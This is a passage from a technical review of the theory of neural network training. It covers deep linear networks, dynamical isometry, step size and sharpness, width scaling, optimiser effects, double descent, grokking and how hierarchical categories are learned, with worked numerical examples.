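Saxe and colleagues found this pattern numerically in products of 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) gives (L+1)^(L+1)/L^L as the largest squared singular value of a product of L such matrices when they are very wide. This is 4 for one matrix and about 273 for 100.

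An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the singular values stay at 1 at any depth. Saxe and colleagues call this property dynamical isometry. For nonlinear networks, they apply the term to the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output, and require its singular values to be close to 1.

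"Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks" reports training linear networks with up to 100 layers on handwritten digits, with the step size tuned for each depth. The number of steps needed grew with depth when the starting weights were normally distributed, but levelled off when they were random orthogonal matrices. The gap was modest at around six layers, and each step still takes more computation in a deeper network. Orthogonal weights work well because they start the network's strengths near 1 instead of near zero, which avoids the long plateau. They also remove most of the stage-by-stage learning described earlier, since that depends on small starting weights.

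### From tanh networks to ReLU networks

In a nonlinear network, each layer multiplies the Jacobian by its weight matrix and then by the slope φ'(z) of each hidden unit. A tanh unit with a small input has a slope close to 1, so a tanh network can nearly keep the isometry of a linear one. Saxe and colleagues computed the Jacobian of a 100-layer tanh network with orthogonal weights and found that a sizeable share of its singular values stayed within a moderate range.

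For ReLU the slopes are 0 or 1, and about half of a layer's units are inactive for any given input. Each inactive unit removes one dimension from the signal, so at least about half of the Jacobian's singular values are exactly zero after one layer. To keep the average squared singular value at 1, the weights must be larger by a factor of √2, which stretches the remaining directions. Pennington and colleagues proved that with orthogonal weights and very wide layers, the largest squared singular value of a ReLU network then grows as

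L^L / (L − 1)^(L−1), or about 2.7 L.

For 100 layers this is about 270, almost the same as for a linear network with normally distributed weights. With independent normal weights, it is about twice as large.

Hard tanh, by contrast, leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest. If a fraction p of the units is in the unclipped range, the formula for the largest squared singular value with orthogonal weights is multiplied by (1 − p)/p. For ReLU, p is fixed at 1/2, but for hard tanh, smaller signals bring p closer to 1. With p = 0.99, the largest squared singular value at 100 layers is only 2.7. A hard tanh network therefore achieves isometry by starting out almost linear.

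Pennington and colleagues then trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Orthogonal tanh networks that started nearly linear learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. The ranking was the same with plain gradient descent, momentum, RMSProp and Adam. Unlike in the linear theory, the tanh networks' training time grew with the square root of the depth instead of staying constant, and perfect isometry at the start was not the best choice. A slightly nonlinear start preserved isometry for longer and gave faster learning and higher accuracy.

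Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the method to convolutional networks. They trained two 4,000-layer tanh networks on handwritten digits. The network with normally distributed initial weights was still below 60 per cent accuracy after about 60 passes through the data, while the one with orthogonal initial weights reached 95 per cent after about 7.

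Orthogonal filters alone were not enough for good predictions on photographs. Each convolutional layer mixes neighbouring positions, and thousands of layers blur the spatial detail. A 2,048-layer network fitted its training data but reached only about 70 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues fixed this by placing all of a filter's starting weight at its centre. They then trained networks of 10,000 layers without skip connections or normalisation, and reached 82 per cent on CIFAR-10.

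The extra depth did not improve accuracy. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9 per cent, and Xiao and colleagues report that test accuracy stops improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. The linear theory correctly predicted which networks would be trainable, but it does not predict whether a deeper network will be more accurate.

### Making a ReLU network start out linear

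The theorem by Pennington and colleagues rules out isometry for ReLU networks whose weight matrices are random, either with independent normal entries or drawn uniformly from the orthogonal matrices. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, avoid the problem by starting the units in mirrored pairs, so that when one unit has the input z, its partner has −z. The next layer gives the two units opposite weights, and

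max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z.

Together, the two units in a pair pass on their full input, so the network initially computes a linear function. The matrix that generates the pairs can be orthogonal, which gives the signals z perfect isometry. The two units are active on different inputs, so they receive different gradients, and the network can become nonlinear during training. However, the network starts with half as many independent units.

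With the usual starting weights, every ReLU layer makes the signals from two different inputs more alike on average, so a deep network can hardly tell them apart. Mirrored weights also solve this problem. Burkholz and Dubatovka trained networks with up to 10 hidden layers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Networks with the usual weights became less accurate as depth increased, while the mirrored networks were more accurate and stayed stable.

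### Extra linear layers as an adaptive step size

Adding layers to a linear network does not change what it can compute, so any change in training speed comes from depth itself. Arora, Cohen and Hazan showed in 2018 that the extra layers act like an adaptive step size. This is easy to see in Cohen and Razin's equation for a one-output network with balanced weights.

The product of the layers is then a single row of weights, w. In the equation, W W^T is the number ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and W^T W is ‖w‖² times the projection onto the direction of w. Of the L terms in the sum, one contains the whole gradient, and the other L − 1 contain only its component along w. All of them have the same factor, so

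dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2 − 2/L) (g + (L − 1) g_w),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and g_w is its component along w. A one-layer model follows dw/dt = −g. Depth therefore changes two things. The effective step size grows as the weights grow, and movement along the current direction of w is L times as fast as movement in other directions.

For squared error, adding depth speeds up training only with certain data. Suppose two inputs have variances 1 and 0.01. The step size must be small enough for the fastest-learning direction, so the slowest one determines how long training takes. In a one-layer model, the two speeds differ by a factor of 100. If the correct weights lie entirely on the low-variance input, then near the solution a two-layer network learns that input twice as fast relative to the other, and the factor falls to 50. With four layers it is 25. If the correct weights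 lie on the high-variance input, two layers raise the factor to 200. Starting from small weights also adds a plateau that the one-layer model lacks.

Depth is more useful when the loss raises the error to a power above two. With fourth powers, the curvature is large when the error is large and almost disappears near the solution, so a fixed step that is safe at the start is much too small at the end. Depth partly corrects this by making the effective step grow with the weights.

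In a ReLU network, depth also adds functions that the network can compute. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved that each additional layer can save exponentially many units. For d inputs and any fixed number k ≥ 2 of weight matrices, there is a function with values between 0 and 1 that a network with k + 1 matrices can compute exactly with width growing only like d⁴. Any network with k matrices has an average squared error of at least 1/24 on this function unless its width exceeds 2^d/(2d(k − 1)). For 50 inputs and k = 3, that is more than 5 trillion units.

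The proof uses inputs that lie exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling them to an ordinary range makes the function exponentially steep, so the theorem does not show that everyday tasks need many layers. Safran also proved a separation for inputs between 0 and 1. A network with three weight matrices needs exponentially many units in its first layer to represent a certain function with moderate slopes, but a network with four does not. This result applies only when the network must match the function exactly.

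When a deeper ReLU network performs better, the cause can be easier training, the ability to represent more functions, or both. Linear networks isolate the effect of depth on training.

### Step size and sharpness

The sharpness of a loss is its largest curvature at the current weights, given by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. For the loss hx²/2, the curvature is h, and a gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and x diverges.

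Cohen and others found in 2021 that practical networks train close to this limit. Simon and colleagues describe the experiments, in which three types of network learned CIFAR-10 with gradient descent on the full dataset, at several step sizes. In each case, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it, which is called the edge of stability. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, training at that sharpness would stall or diverge, but these networks kept learning.

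The two-weight network partly illustrates how step size limits where gradient descent can settle. At a perfect solution, w_2 w_1 = 1, a small change (δ_1, δ_2) in the weights changes the output by w_2 δ_1 + w_1 δ_2, so the sharpness is w_1² + w_2². It is 2 at the balanced solution (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 20, which includes (1, 1) but not (10, 0.1).

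Now start at w_1 = 5 and w_2 = 0. Gradient flow keeps w_1² − w_2² at 25, so it ends at a solution with a sharpness of about 25. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can't stay there:

| Step | w_1 | w_2 | Output for x = 1 | w_1² − w_2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 4.93 | −0.25 | −1.23 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 4.60 | −0.68 | −3.12 | 20.7 |
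| 5 | 4.32 | 1.22 | 5.27 | 17.2 |
| 6 | 3.81 | −0.63 | −2.39 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 3.50 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 3.51 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 12.2 |

The output jumps back and forth across the target, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 9.1 at step 5. Finite steps do not exactly conserve the imbalance w_1² − w_2², and the large errors make it shrink quickly. Once the reachable solutions are flat enough for the step size, the oscillation dies out. Training ends with a sharpness of about 12.4, half that of the gradient-flow solution.

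The two-weight network reproduces the stability limit, the temporary rise in the loss and the move to a flatter solution, but not the long period at the edge of stability. In practical networks, the sharpness climbs to 2/η at each step size η tested and stays there while the loss keeps falling. In the two-weight network, training from small equal weights ends with a sharpness of 2 for any sufficiently small step. If the weights start unequal, the sharpness falls below the limit and training finishes within a few steps.

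Simon and colleagues cite proofs that sharpness also increases during training in deep linear networks, but say there is still no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks. Researchers understand better why the increase stops at 2/η. Damian and others showed in 2022 that oscillations in a sharp direction push the weights towards regions with less curvature. In 2025, Cohen and others found that gradient flow with a penalty on curvature closely follows the average path of full-batch training in realistic networks. This suggests that results derived for gradient flow need a correction for large steps but remain a useful starting point.

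### Transferring settings between widths

Training a large model many times to find the best step size is expensive, so developers would like to find it on a small model. A linear network with one input, n hidden units and one output shows why this can fail:

f(x) = (a_1 b_1 + ... + a_n b_n) x.

With the usual initialisation, each a_i has a typical size of 1 and each b_i a typical size of 1/√n. If x² averages 1, a step of size η changes the overall coefficient by η times the error times the sum of the squared weights, which is about n + 1. The largest stable step is therefore about 2/(n + 1), or 0.02 for 100 units and 0.002 for 1,000. With such small steps, the a-weights hardly move in a wide network, so training is lazy.

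Starting the b-weights at a typical size of 1/n, multiplying the step size of the a-weights by n, and dividing that of the b-weights by n fixes both problems. A step then changes the coefficient by about 2η times the error at every width, so the best η no longer depends on n. The a-weights also move by an amount that does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the network learns features.

The general version of this scaling, known as the maximal update parameterisation or μP, also applies to nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Yang and others trained transformers of different widths on text. With the usual scaling, the best step size fell as the width increased. With μP it stayed nearly constant, so a step size tuned on a narrow model also worked on a wide one.

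This lesson carries over well because it depends mainly on how sums over many units grow with width, which is similar for many activation functions. However, the argument strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and the width of practical models is much smaller than the size of their datasets. Simon and colleagues suggest addressing this mismatch with analyses in which data and model size grow together, such as Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2025 study of transfer in deep linear networks.

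### Adam and Muon

Most exact solutions assume gradient flow, but developers usually train large models with other optimisers, such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. In an idealised version, every weight moves at the same constant speed, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

Idealised Adam removes the feedback between layers. In the two-weight network started at w_1 = w_2 = 0.01, idealised Adam with speed 1 reaches the solution at time 0.99 without a plateau, whereas gradient flow takes 4.6 units of time to get halfway. The conservation law also changes: while both weights are positive and growing, w_1 − w_2 stays constant instead of w_1² − w_2². Idealised Adam therefore ends at about (5.19, 0.19) when started from (5, 0).

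Adam also breaks a key step in the linear theory, in which a rotation separates the data into independent modes. The rotation does not affect gradient flow, but Adam rescales each weight separately, so its path depends on the choice of coordinates. Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole, so its idealised spectral version keeps the modes separate. This version learns all modes at the same speed, which makes training faster, but it no longer learns strong modes before weak ones.

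*To Use or not to Use Muon* tests whether this difference matters outside linear networks. A convolutional network learned to classify handwritten digits in images that also had one extra pixel, whose position gave away the answer. The network relied mainly on the digit for much longer with stochastic gradient descent than with Muon, and by the end of training with Muon it depended more on the pixel than on the digit. On images without the pixel, gradient descent did better if the pixel had been faint in training, and Muon did better if it had been bright, because gradient descent learned a bright pixel before the digit.

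Another experiment in the paper used a linear network with seven types of input and seven types of output, connected through one shared hidden layer. Each input type encoded the same four numbers in its own way, and the network had to produce the same output vector for a given number regardless of type. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output type. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank 4 that also worked for the other 35. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the rest, and its hidden layer had a higher effective rank. Similarly, a small transformer trained with gradient descent generalised to related data it had not seen, while one trained with Muon did not.

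## What do the simplified models predict about test error?

Linear networks learn real patterns before they learn noise, so their test error falls early in training and later rises. It also spikes when the number of training examples is close to the number of input features. For quadratic networks, theorists have formulas for how fast the loss falls with more training, more data and more hidden units. The formulas usually assume normally distributed inputs, but ReLU networks show many of the same effects.

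### Noise as a set of weak modes

*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) studies a linear network that learns from noisy examples. Each training output is the correct output, given by a low-rank matrix W*, plus random noise. With whitened inputs, the network learns from the correlation matrix Σ_yx = W* + Z, where Z comes from the noise.

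The noise matrix Z has its own singular values, so it adds modes unrelated to the task. With N inputs, N outputs and noise entries of variance 1/N, the strengths of these modes range from 0 to about 2 when N is large. The noise also makes a real mode of strength s > 1 appear in the data with strength s + 1/s, and with its input and output directions each off by some angle. The product of the cosines of these two angles is 1 − 1/s². A real mode weaker than 1 can't be told apart from the noise.

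Take one real mode of strength 3. It appears in the data with strength 3.33, and its directions overlap with the true ones by 8/9. Add the strongest noise mode, which has strength 2 in the data and 0 in reality. If a and b are the network's strengths in these two modes, the squared test error, measured against noise-free outputs, is

(a² − 2 · a · 3 · 8/9 + 9) + b².

Both modes follow the logistic curve from a starting strength of 0.001:

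| Time | Signal mode, a | Noise mode, b | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 15.1 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| 1.25 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.57 | 0.24 | 3.7 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 1.98 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

The best time to stop training is about 1.4, when the network has learned most of the signal and little of the noise. Training error keeps falling after that, but only because the network is fitting the noise.

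A real problem has many noise modes. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, there are 99. A fully trained network computes W* + Z, so its test error is the sum of the squared noise entries, about 100, which is 11 times the error of always answering zero. Stopping training at a time of about 1.4 still gives a test error of about 2.1, because almost none of the noise modes have grown by then.

A one-layer model does much worse here, with a test error of 8.3 even at the best stopping time. At time t, all its modes have reached the same fraction of their final values, 1 − e^(−t), so it cannot learn the signal without learning the noise at the same rate. With whitened inputs, early stopping therefore helps mainly because a deeper network learns strong modes first.

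Early stopping is still a compromise when the task has several real modes. The ideal strength for the mode above is 2.67, lower than the 3.33 in the data because the mode's directions are partly wrong. While the network is still learning a weaker mode, the strong one grows past its ideal strength. Lampinen and Ganguli's method avoids this by calculating the ideal strength of each visible mode from the data and deleting the rest. Its test error is never higher than that of gradient descent, which cannot adjust the modes separately.

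### How well this matches simulations

The formulas closely matched simulated networks with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, including networks with three hidden layers. Networks that started from random weights learned more slowly than the theory predicted, especially the deeper ones, but their best test errors were nearly identical to the predictions. At the best stopping time, the error depends on the strengths of the real modes and hardly at all on the number of hidden units, as long as there are enough to learn the task.

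The theory also explains why networks take longer to fit randomised outputs. Randomising the outputs spreads the variance of the few strong modes over all modes, so the network has no strong mode to learn quickly.

Training on two tasks at once can let a network learn a weak mode that noise would otherwise hide. Lampinen and Ganguli gave a network two tasks with shared inputs and separate outputs. A task too weak to learn on its own became learnable next to a stronger task that used similar input directions. It made no difference whether the two tasks required similar outputs. If the first task was already strong, adding a second reduced the test error only when their input directions matched very closely, and otherwise raised it slightly.

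In simulations, networks with leaky ReLU units went through the same stages as linear networks, with early drops in test error, a plateau and then overfitting. But they started to overfit earlier, particularly with three hidden layers. Lampinen and Ganguli suspect this is because noise can grow along with a strong mode in a nonlinear network, whereas perpendicular modes in a linear network grow independently.

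### The peak where examples match inputs

Whitened inputs hide another source of error. In a finite sample, the inputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, just by chance. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated what this does to a one-layer linear model with N inputs and P noisy examples. Let λ be the sum of the squared training inputs along one direction, with inputs scaled so that each example has length 1 on average. If the weights start at zero, the direction's error at time t is

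w² e^(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²,

where w² is the average squared size of a true weight and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the signal the model has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has fitted. A small λ makes the final noise error large, because the model needs a large weight to fit noise with tiny inputs. It also makes learning slow, so the worst errors arrive last.

With w² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, averaging over all directions gives the test error after unlimited training:

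| Examples per input, P/N | Final test error |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 20 |
| 1.01 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.25 |

The error goes down, up and down again as the number of examples grows. This is double descent, a name more often used for the same pattern as a model gets larger. The peak comes from directions with small but nonzero λ. The smallest nonzero λ is 0.09 when P/N is 0.5 and 0.17 when P/N is 2, and it approaches zero as P/N approaches 1. When there are fewer examples than inputs, many directions have λ = 0, and the weights there never change. This does no harm if they start at zero, but large starting weights in those directions would remain and add to the test error.

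Early stopping almost removes the peak. The best stopping time for a single direction is ln(1 + λw²/σ²)/λ, which is 1.8 for λ = 1 and 4.9 for λ = 0.01. At time 5, the noise error in the λ = 0.01 direction is 0.05, compared with 20 after unlimited training. One stopping time therefore suits most directions fairly well. Advani and colleagues found that early stopping brought test error within 3 per cent of the best possible, which ideally tuned weight decay achieves.

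They also analysed deeper linear networks with one output that start from small weights. All directions then share one speed factor, which is small at first and causes the usual plateau. Directions with small λ are still learned last, so early stopping works as before.

### Double descent and the size of the network

The peak in a linear model's test error depends on the number of inputs, and adding hidden units doesn't move it. In a ReLU network, adding hidden units does move the peak because each one is a new feature. Advani and colleagues tested this by training only the output weights of ReLU networks on 300 examples with 15 inputs each, generated by a target network with 30 hidden units. Overfitting was worst with about 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equalled the number of examples.

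With early stopping, the largest network Advani and colleagues tried, with 16,326 hidden units, had the lowest test error. After very long training, the best network had about 60 units. The noise in this experiment was as strong as the signal, and they note that whether a large or small network does better after long training depends on the amount of noise. The hidden layer was random and fixed, so the model was linear in its trainable weights. The experiment supports the linear theory for ReLU features, but it doesn't test what happens when the features change during training.

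### Bayesian linear networks

Theorists can also study a typical network that fits the data, regardless of how it was found. In the Bayesian approach, they draw all the weights from a normal distribution, called the prior, and keep only the networks that fit the training data. The distribution of the remaining networks is called the posterior. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved for the posterior of linear networks when the width, number of inputs and number of examples all grow in proportion. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, found exact formulas for networks with one output and any depth and width, trained on any dataset with no more examples than inputs.

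The average prediction of the remaining networks comes from the shortest weight vector that fits the data, regardless of depth or width. Depth and width affect only how much predictions vary between networks along input directions that the training data don't cover.

Suppose a network has 200 inputs and 100 examples. Each weight has variance 1 divided by the width of the layer below, so the network's overall weight vector has an expected squared length of 1. Suppose also that the shortest vector that fits the data has a squared length of 2. The examples determine the weights in only half of the directions, so extrapolating to all of them gives a total of about 4. This extrapolation isn't justified in a one-layer model, because its weights are independent and the known directions give no information about the others. In a deep network, every input passes through the same random hidden layers,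 so large weights in the known directions make large weights in the others more likely.

Hanin and Zlokapa proved that for large networks, how far the posterior follows the hint depends on a single number, the effective depth

λ = (hidden layers × examples) / width.

If ν is the squared length estimated from the data, the posterior uses ν/(1 + t), where t solves ν = (1 + t)e^(λt). For ν = 4, the posterior uses 1 at λ = 0, 2.2 at λ = 1, 3.6 at λ = 10 and 3.9 at λ = 100. With 100 examples and layers of 1,000 units, λ = 1 corresponds to 10 hidden layers and λ = 10 to 100. The theorem covers networks whose width is much larger than the number of layers and examples, so these figures are approximate.

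Hanin and Zlokapa call the limit of large λ optimal because it makes the training data as probable as possible under the model. In this limit, a very deep network with a standard prior matches a shallow one whose prior was tuned to the data. But the limit does not necessarily give the lowest test error. If ν is 4, a network drawn at random from the posterior has a larger squared error as λ grows, because it makes larger random guesses in the unseen directions. The posterior's uncertainty becomes more realistic, but its average prediction does not improve.

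Li and Sompolinsky's condition for the effect of width follows the same logic. If the data imply a longer weight vector than the prior does, wider networks have lower test error because they stay closer to the prior. If the data imply a shorter one, wider networks have higher test error. With this prior, the error only rises or only falls as width grows, so there is no double descent in the number of hidden units. If the prior variance is too large, test error can also grow without limit as layers are added. This happens when each weight has variance σ² divided by the layer width and σ²(1 − examples/width) is above 1.

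Li and Sompolinsky extended their formulas to ReLU networks by an approximate argument, and the predictions largely agreed with simulations of networks of modest depth. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the linear approach to other nonlinear networks. Its approximate theory matches sampling experiments on several architectures and datasets, particularly when the number of examples is no larger than the width. According to *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026), later work also extends the exact results to linear networks with convolutional layers.

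We can learn little about the benefits of feature learning from deep linear networks. *Lecture notes* (2026) cites a result that, when a deep linear network learns from a target network, feature learning changes the test error only through second-order and smaller corrections. The benefit is much larger in quadratic networks.

### How the loss falls in quadratic networks

Ben Arous and colleagues also worked out how the test loss of their quadratic networks depends on training time, data and width. As described earlier, the networks have d normally distributed inputs and k squaring units. The target has r perpendicular directions, the j-th with strength j^(−α), and r grows with d but more slowly.

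As before, the network estimates a matrix and learns its strong directions first. The time needed for direction j is proportional to 1/j^(−α) = j^α, so after time t the network has learned about t^(1/α) directions. The remaining loss is the sum of j^(−2α) over the others. If α is above 1/2, this sum is finite and shrinks like t^(−(2α−1)/α). The width limits the loss in the same way, since k units can learn only k directions. Together,

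loss ≈ t^(−(2α−1)/α) + k^(−(2α−1)),

up to constant factors, with time measured in units proportional to log d. For α = 1, ten times more training cuts the first term to a tenth, and ten times more units do the same to the second. For α = 1.5, the exponents are 4/3 and 2.

The loss along each direction plateaus and then drops suddenly, and the drops add up to a smooth curve, as in the model of skills by Nam and colleagues. If α is below 1/2, the weak directions together contain most of the signal. The network then needs a width proportional to r and a training time proportional to r log d, and the loss no longer follows a simple power law.

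The same exponents apply to the number of examples if the network sees each example only once. For α above 1/2, the number needed is proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. Lazy networks need about d² examples, because they must estimate every coefficient of the quadratic function separately. When α is below 1/2, the proof requires about d r^(1+α) examples, and Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that d r would be enough.

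These results about data are for a modified training method that keeps the units' weight vectors perpendicular and equal in length, followed by a short fitting step on new examples. Ben Arous and colleagues expect ordinary gradient descent to do as well, and their simulations support this.

Learning a target with nearly as many equally strong directions as its d inputs takes about d² examples, in line with results by Maillard and others (2024) and Erba and others (2025) on quadratic networks of that size. Weight decay helps here because, as in matrix factorisation, it amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours low rank.

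### Comparison with real scaling laws

The loss of large language models also falls as a power law in data, computation and number of weights. The formula for quadratic networks has the same form, a data term plus a size term, but the exponents measured in language models are much smaller. Kaplan and others found exponents below 0.1 in 2020. The time exponent (2α−1)/α drops to 0.1 only if α is about 0.53, just above the point where the power law breaks down. The comparison is loose because language models use a different loss. The theory also takes α as given and doesn't derive it from data. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

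In simulations with ReLU networks, 5,000 inputs and up to 512 hidden units, the loss dropped quickly at first as the networks learned the linear part of the target. It then followed a power law with an exponent close to that of quadratic networks. Late in training the slope changed, probably because of the higher-order parts of ReLU. Networks whose activation had only a linear and a quadratic part did not show this late change. Their measured exponents were 1.08 for α = 1 and 1.38 for α = 1.5, compared with theoretical values of 1 and 1.33.

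These results all depend on normally distributed inputs. Normal inputs make the loss a simple squared distance between two matrices, and they make the linear, quadratic and higher parts of an activation uncorrelated with one another. Other inputs can change the problem completely. For example, if every input is 1 or −1, x_1² is always 1, so a target made of squares of single inputs is constant. Real inputs also vary more in some directions than in others, which would affect the order of learning.

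### Activations that start more slowly

The length of the quadratic network's plateau grows only with log d. With normally distributed inputs, plateaus become far longer if the lowest-order part of the activation is cubic or higher. Theorists call the order of this part the information exponent. It is 1 for ReLU, 2 for z² − 1 and 3 for z³ − 3z. The exponent of z³ is 1 because z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which includes a linear part.

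The exponent q affects how long a unit takes to align with a target direction. Let m be the cosine of the angle between the unit's weights and that direction. With random initial weights in d dimensions, m starts at about 1/√d, and while it is small it grows at a rate proportional to m^(q−1). If d = 10,000, m starts at about 0.01, and the time to reach 1 is about 1 for q = 1, 4.6 for q = 2, 99 for q = 3 and 5,000 for q = 4, ignoring constants and the slowdown near the end.

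Ren and others derived the loss curves for networks with activation exponents above two in 2025. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, the target directions in these networks behave like separate learning problems, which simplifies the proof. With quadratic activations, the directions interact, so the proof has to track the whole matrix. A ReLU network avoids the long initial wait when the target has a linear part, but it can still be slow to learn the target's higher-order parts.

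### Grokking

Grokking is the long delay, mentioned earlier for modular arithmetic, between fitting the training data and becoming accurate on new data.

A similar delay can occur in a one-layer linear model. Suppose the target is x_1 + x_2 and there is no noise. New inputs have variance 1 in both directions, but x_2 has a variance of only 0.0001 in the training set. Starting from zero, the two weights approach their targets at speeds 1 and 0.0001. Count a prediction as correct if it is off by less than 0.1:

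| Time | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 99% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 21% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 54% |
| 30,000 | 100% | 96% |

Predictions on the training examples barely depend on the second weight, so training accuracy is nearly perfect long before the model has learned it. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai reported this kind of grokking in linear models in 2023 and pointed out that the jump can be an artefact of how accuracy is measured. In this example, the squared test error falls smoothly throughout, but test accuracy seems to rise suddenly because it depends on a threshold. The model has no hidden features and does not switch from memorising to understanding.

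In networks with hidden layers, Nam and colleagues attribute grokking to a switch from lazy to rich training. The network first fits the training data with nearly fixed features that generalise poorly, and later learns better ones. Their model is a linear network with one input, f(x) = (a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + ...) x, which learns the target Sx. It shows that the important quantity is the size of the starting weights relative to the target. Let Σ_0 be half the sum of the squared starting weights, and suppose that the network's output starts at zero. By the end of training, each sum a_i + b_i has grown by the square root of

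(S + √(Σ_0² + S²)) / Σ_0.

For S = 1, that factor is about 4.5 if Σ_0 is 0.1, but only 1.05 if Σ_0 is 10. The weights therefore have to change a lot to fit the target if they start small, but only slightly if they start large.

This suggests several ways to remove the delay, such as starting from smaller weights, shrinking the network's output or enlarging the targets. Nam and colleagues describe experiments by Kumar and others in which shrinking the output removed the delay in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and in a small transformer that learned modular addition.

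The one-input model does not explain why the later features generalise better, because it cannot overfit. A single noise-free example with a nonzero input determines the whole function. Gradient flow also stops once the training error is exactly zero, so a later change of features requires some remaining error or another cause, such as weight decay. The one-layer example has a long delay between training and test accuracy, but it has no features that could change, so it cannot describe a transformer that replaces memorised sums with a general rule for modular addition.

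## What do they say about the representations inside a network?

A hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, called the network's representation of that input. Linear networks explain why broad categories separate before narrow ones during training, and why the examples of one class gather at a single point in a classifier's last hidden layer. They do not explain how a ReLU network can store more features than it has units, and their individual hidden units have no fixed meaning. For modular addition, quadratic networks have an exact solution that resembles what researchers found in trained ReLU networks.

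### Broad categories before narrow ones

Children generally learn to tell animals from plants before they learn to tell birds from fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the same order from a linear network with one hidden layer that learns which properties each item has. A small data set in Saxe's *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* has four items and seven properties:

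| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table gives each item one property of its own, although real roses also have leaves. Each item has its own input, which is 1 for that item and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the sum over the four items. The table is then the input-output correlation matrix, and its modes follow from counting shared properties. Each item has 3 properties and shares 2 with its closest relative and 1 with each of the others. The mode common to all items has a squared strength of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The contrast between animals and plants has 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have 3 − 2 = 1.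 The strengths are therefore about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

If every mode starts at 0.001, the logistic formula gives half-learning times of 1.49 for the common mode, 2.15 for animals against plants, and 3.45 for the two narrow distinctions. In a one-layer model, all four modes have a half-learning time of 0.69.

The hidden layer changes in the same order. An item's position along a mode is its entry in that mode times the square root of the mode's current strength. All four items start in almost the same place and move together at first. Then the animals separate from the plants, and finally the two items in each pair separate. At the end of training, the canary is 1.41 from the salmon and 1.65 from the oak.

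The network also temporarily gives the salmon a positive score for flying. When fully learned, the common mode adds 0.25 to this score because one item in four flies, and the animal mode adds another 0.25 because half of the animals fly. The canary-salmon mode contributes −0.5, which brings the score back to zero. With the starting values above, the score climbs to 0.38 at time 2.6 and falls to 0.02 by time 5. In a one-layer model, the three contributions grow in proportion and always cancel. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

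The main evidence that this carries over to nonlinear networks is an older simulation by Rogers and McClelland, in which a multilayer nonlinear network learned about plants and animals. Its hidden layer separated plants from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then individual items. The linear theory reproduces this order, but Saxe and colleagues knew the result when they built the theory, so it explains the order rather than predicting it. They also proved that the order holds beyond one toy data set. If properties pass down a branching tree, with a small chance of changing along each branch, broader distinctions always have larger singular values.

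The network learns stronger distinctions first, and breadth matters only because broad distinctions are usually strong. People often learn "bird" before "animal" or "robin". The theory can accommodate this, because middle-level categories have the strongest modes if they differ sharply enough from one another. This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute with data on children, unless someone measures the strengths independently.

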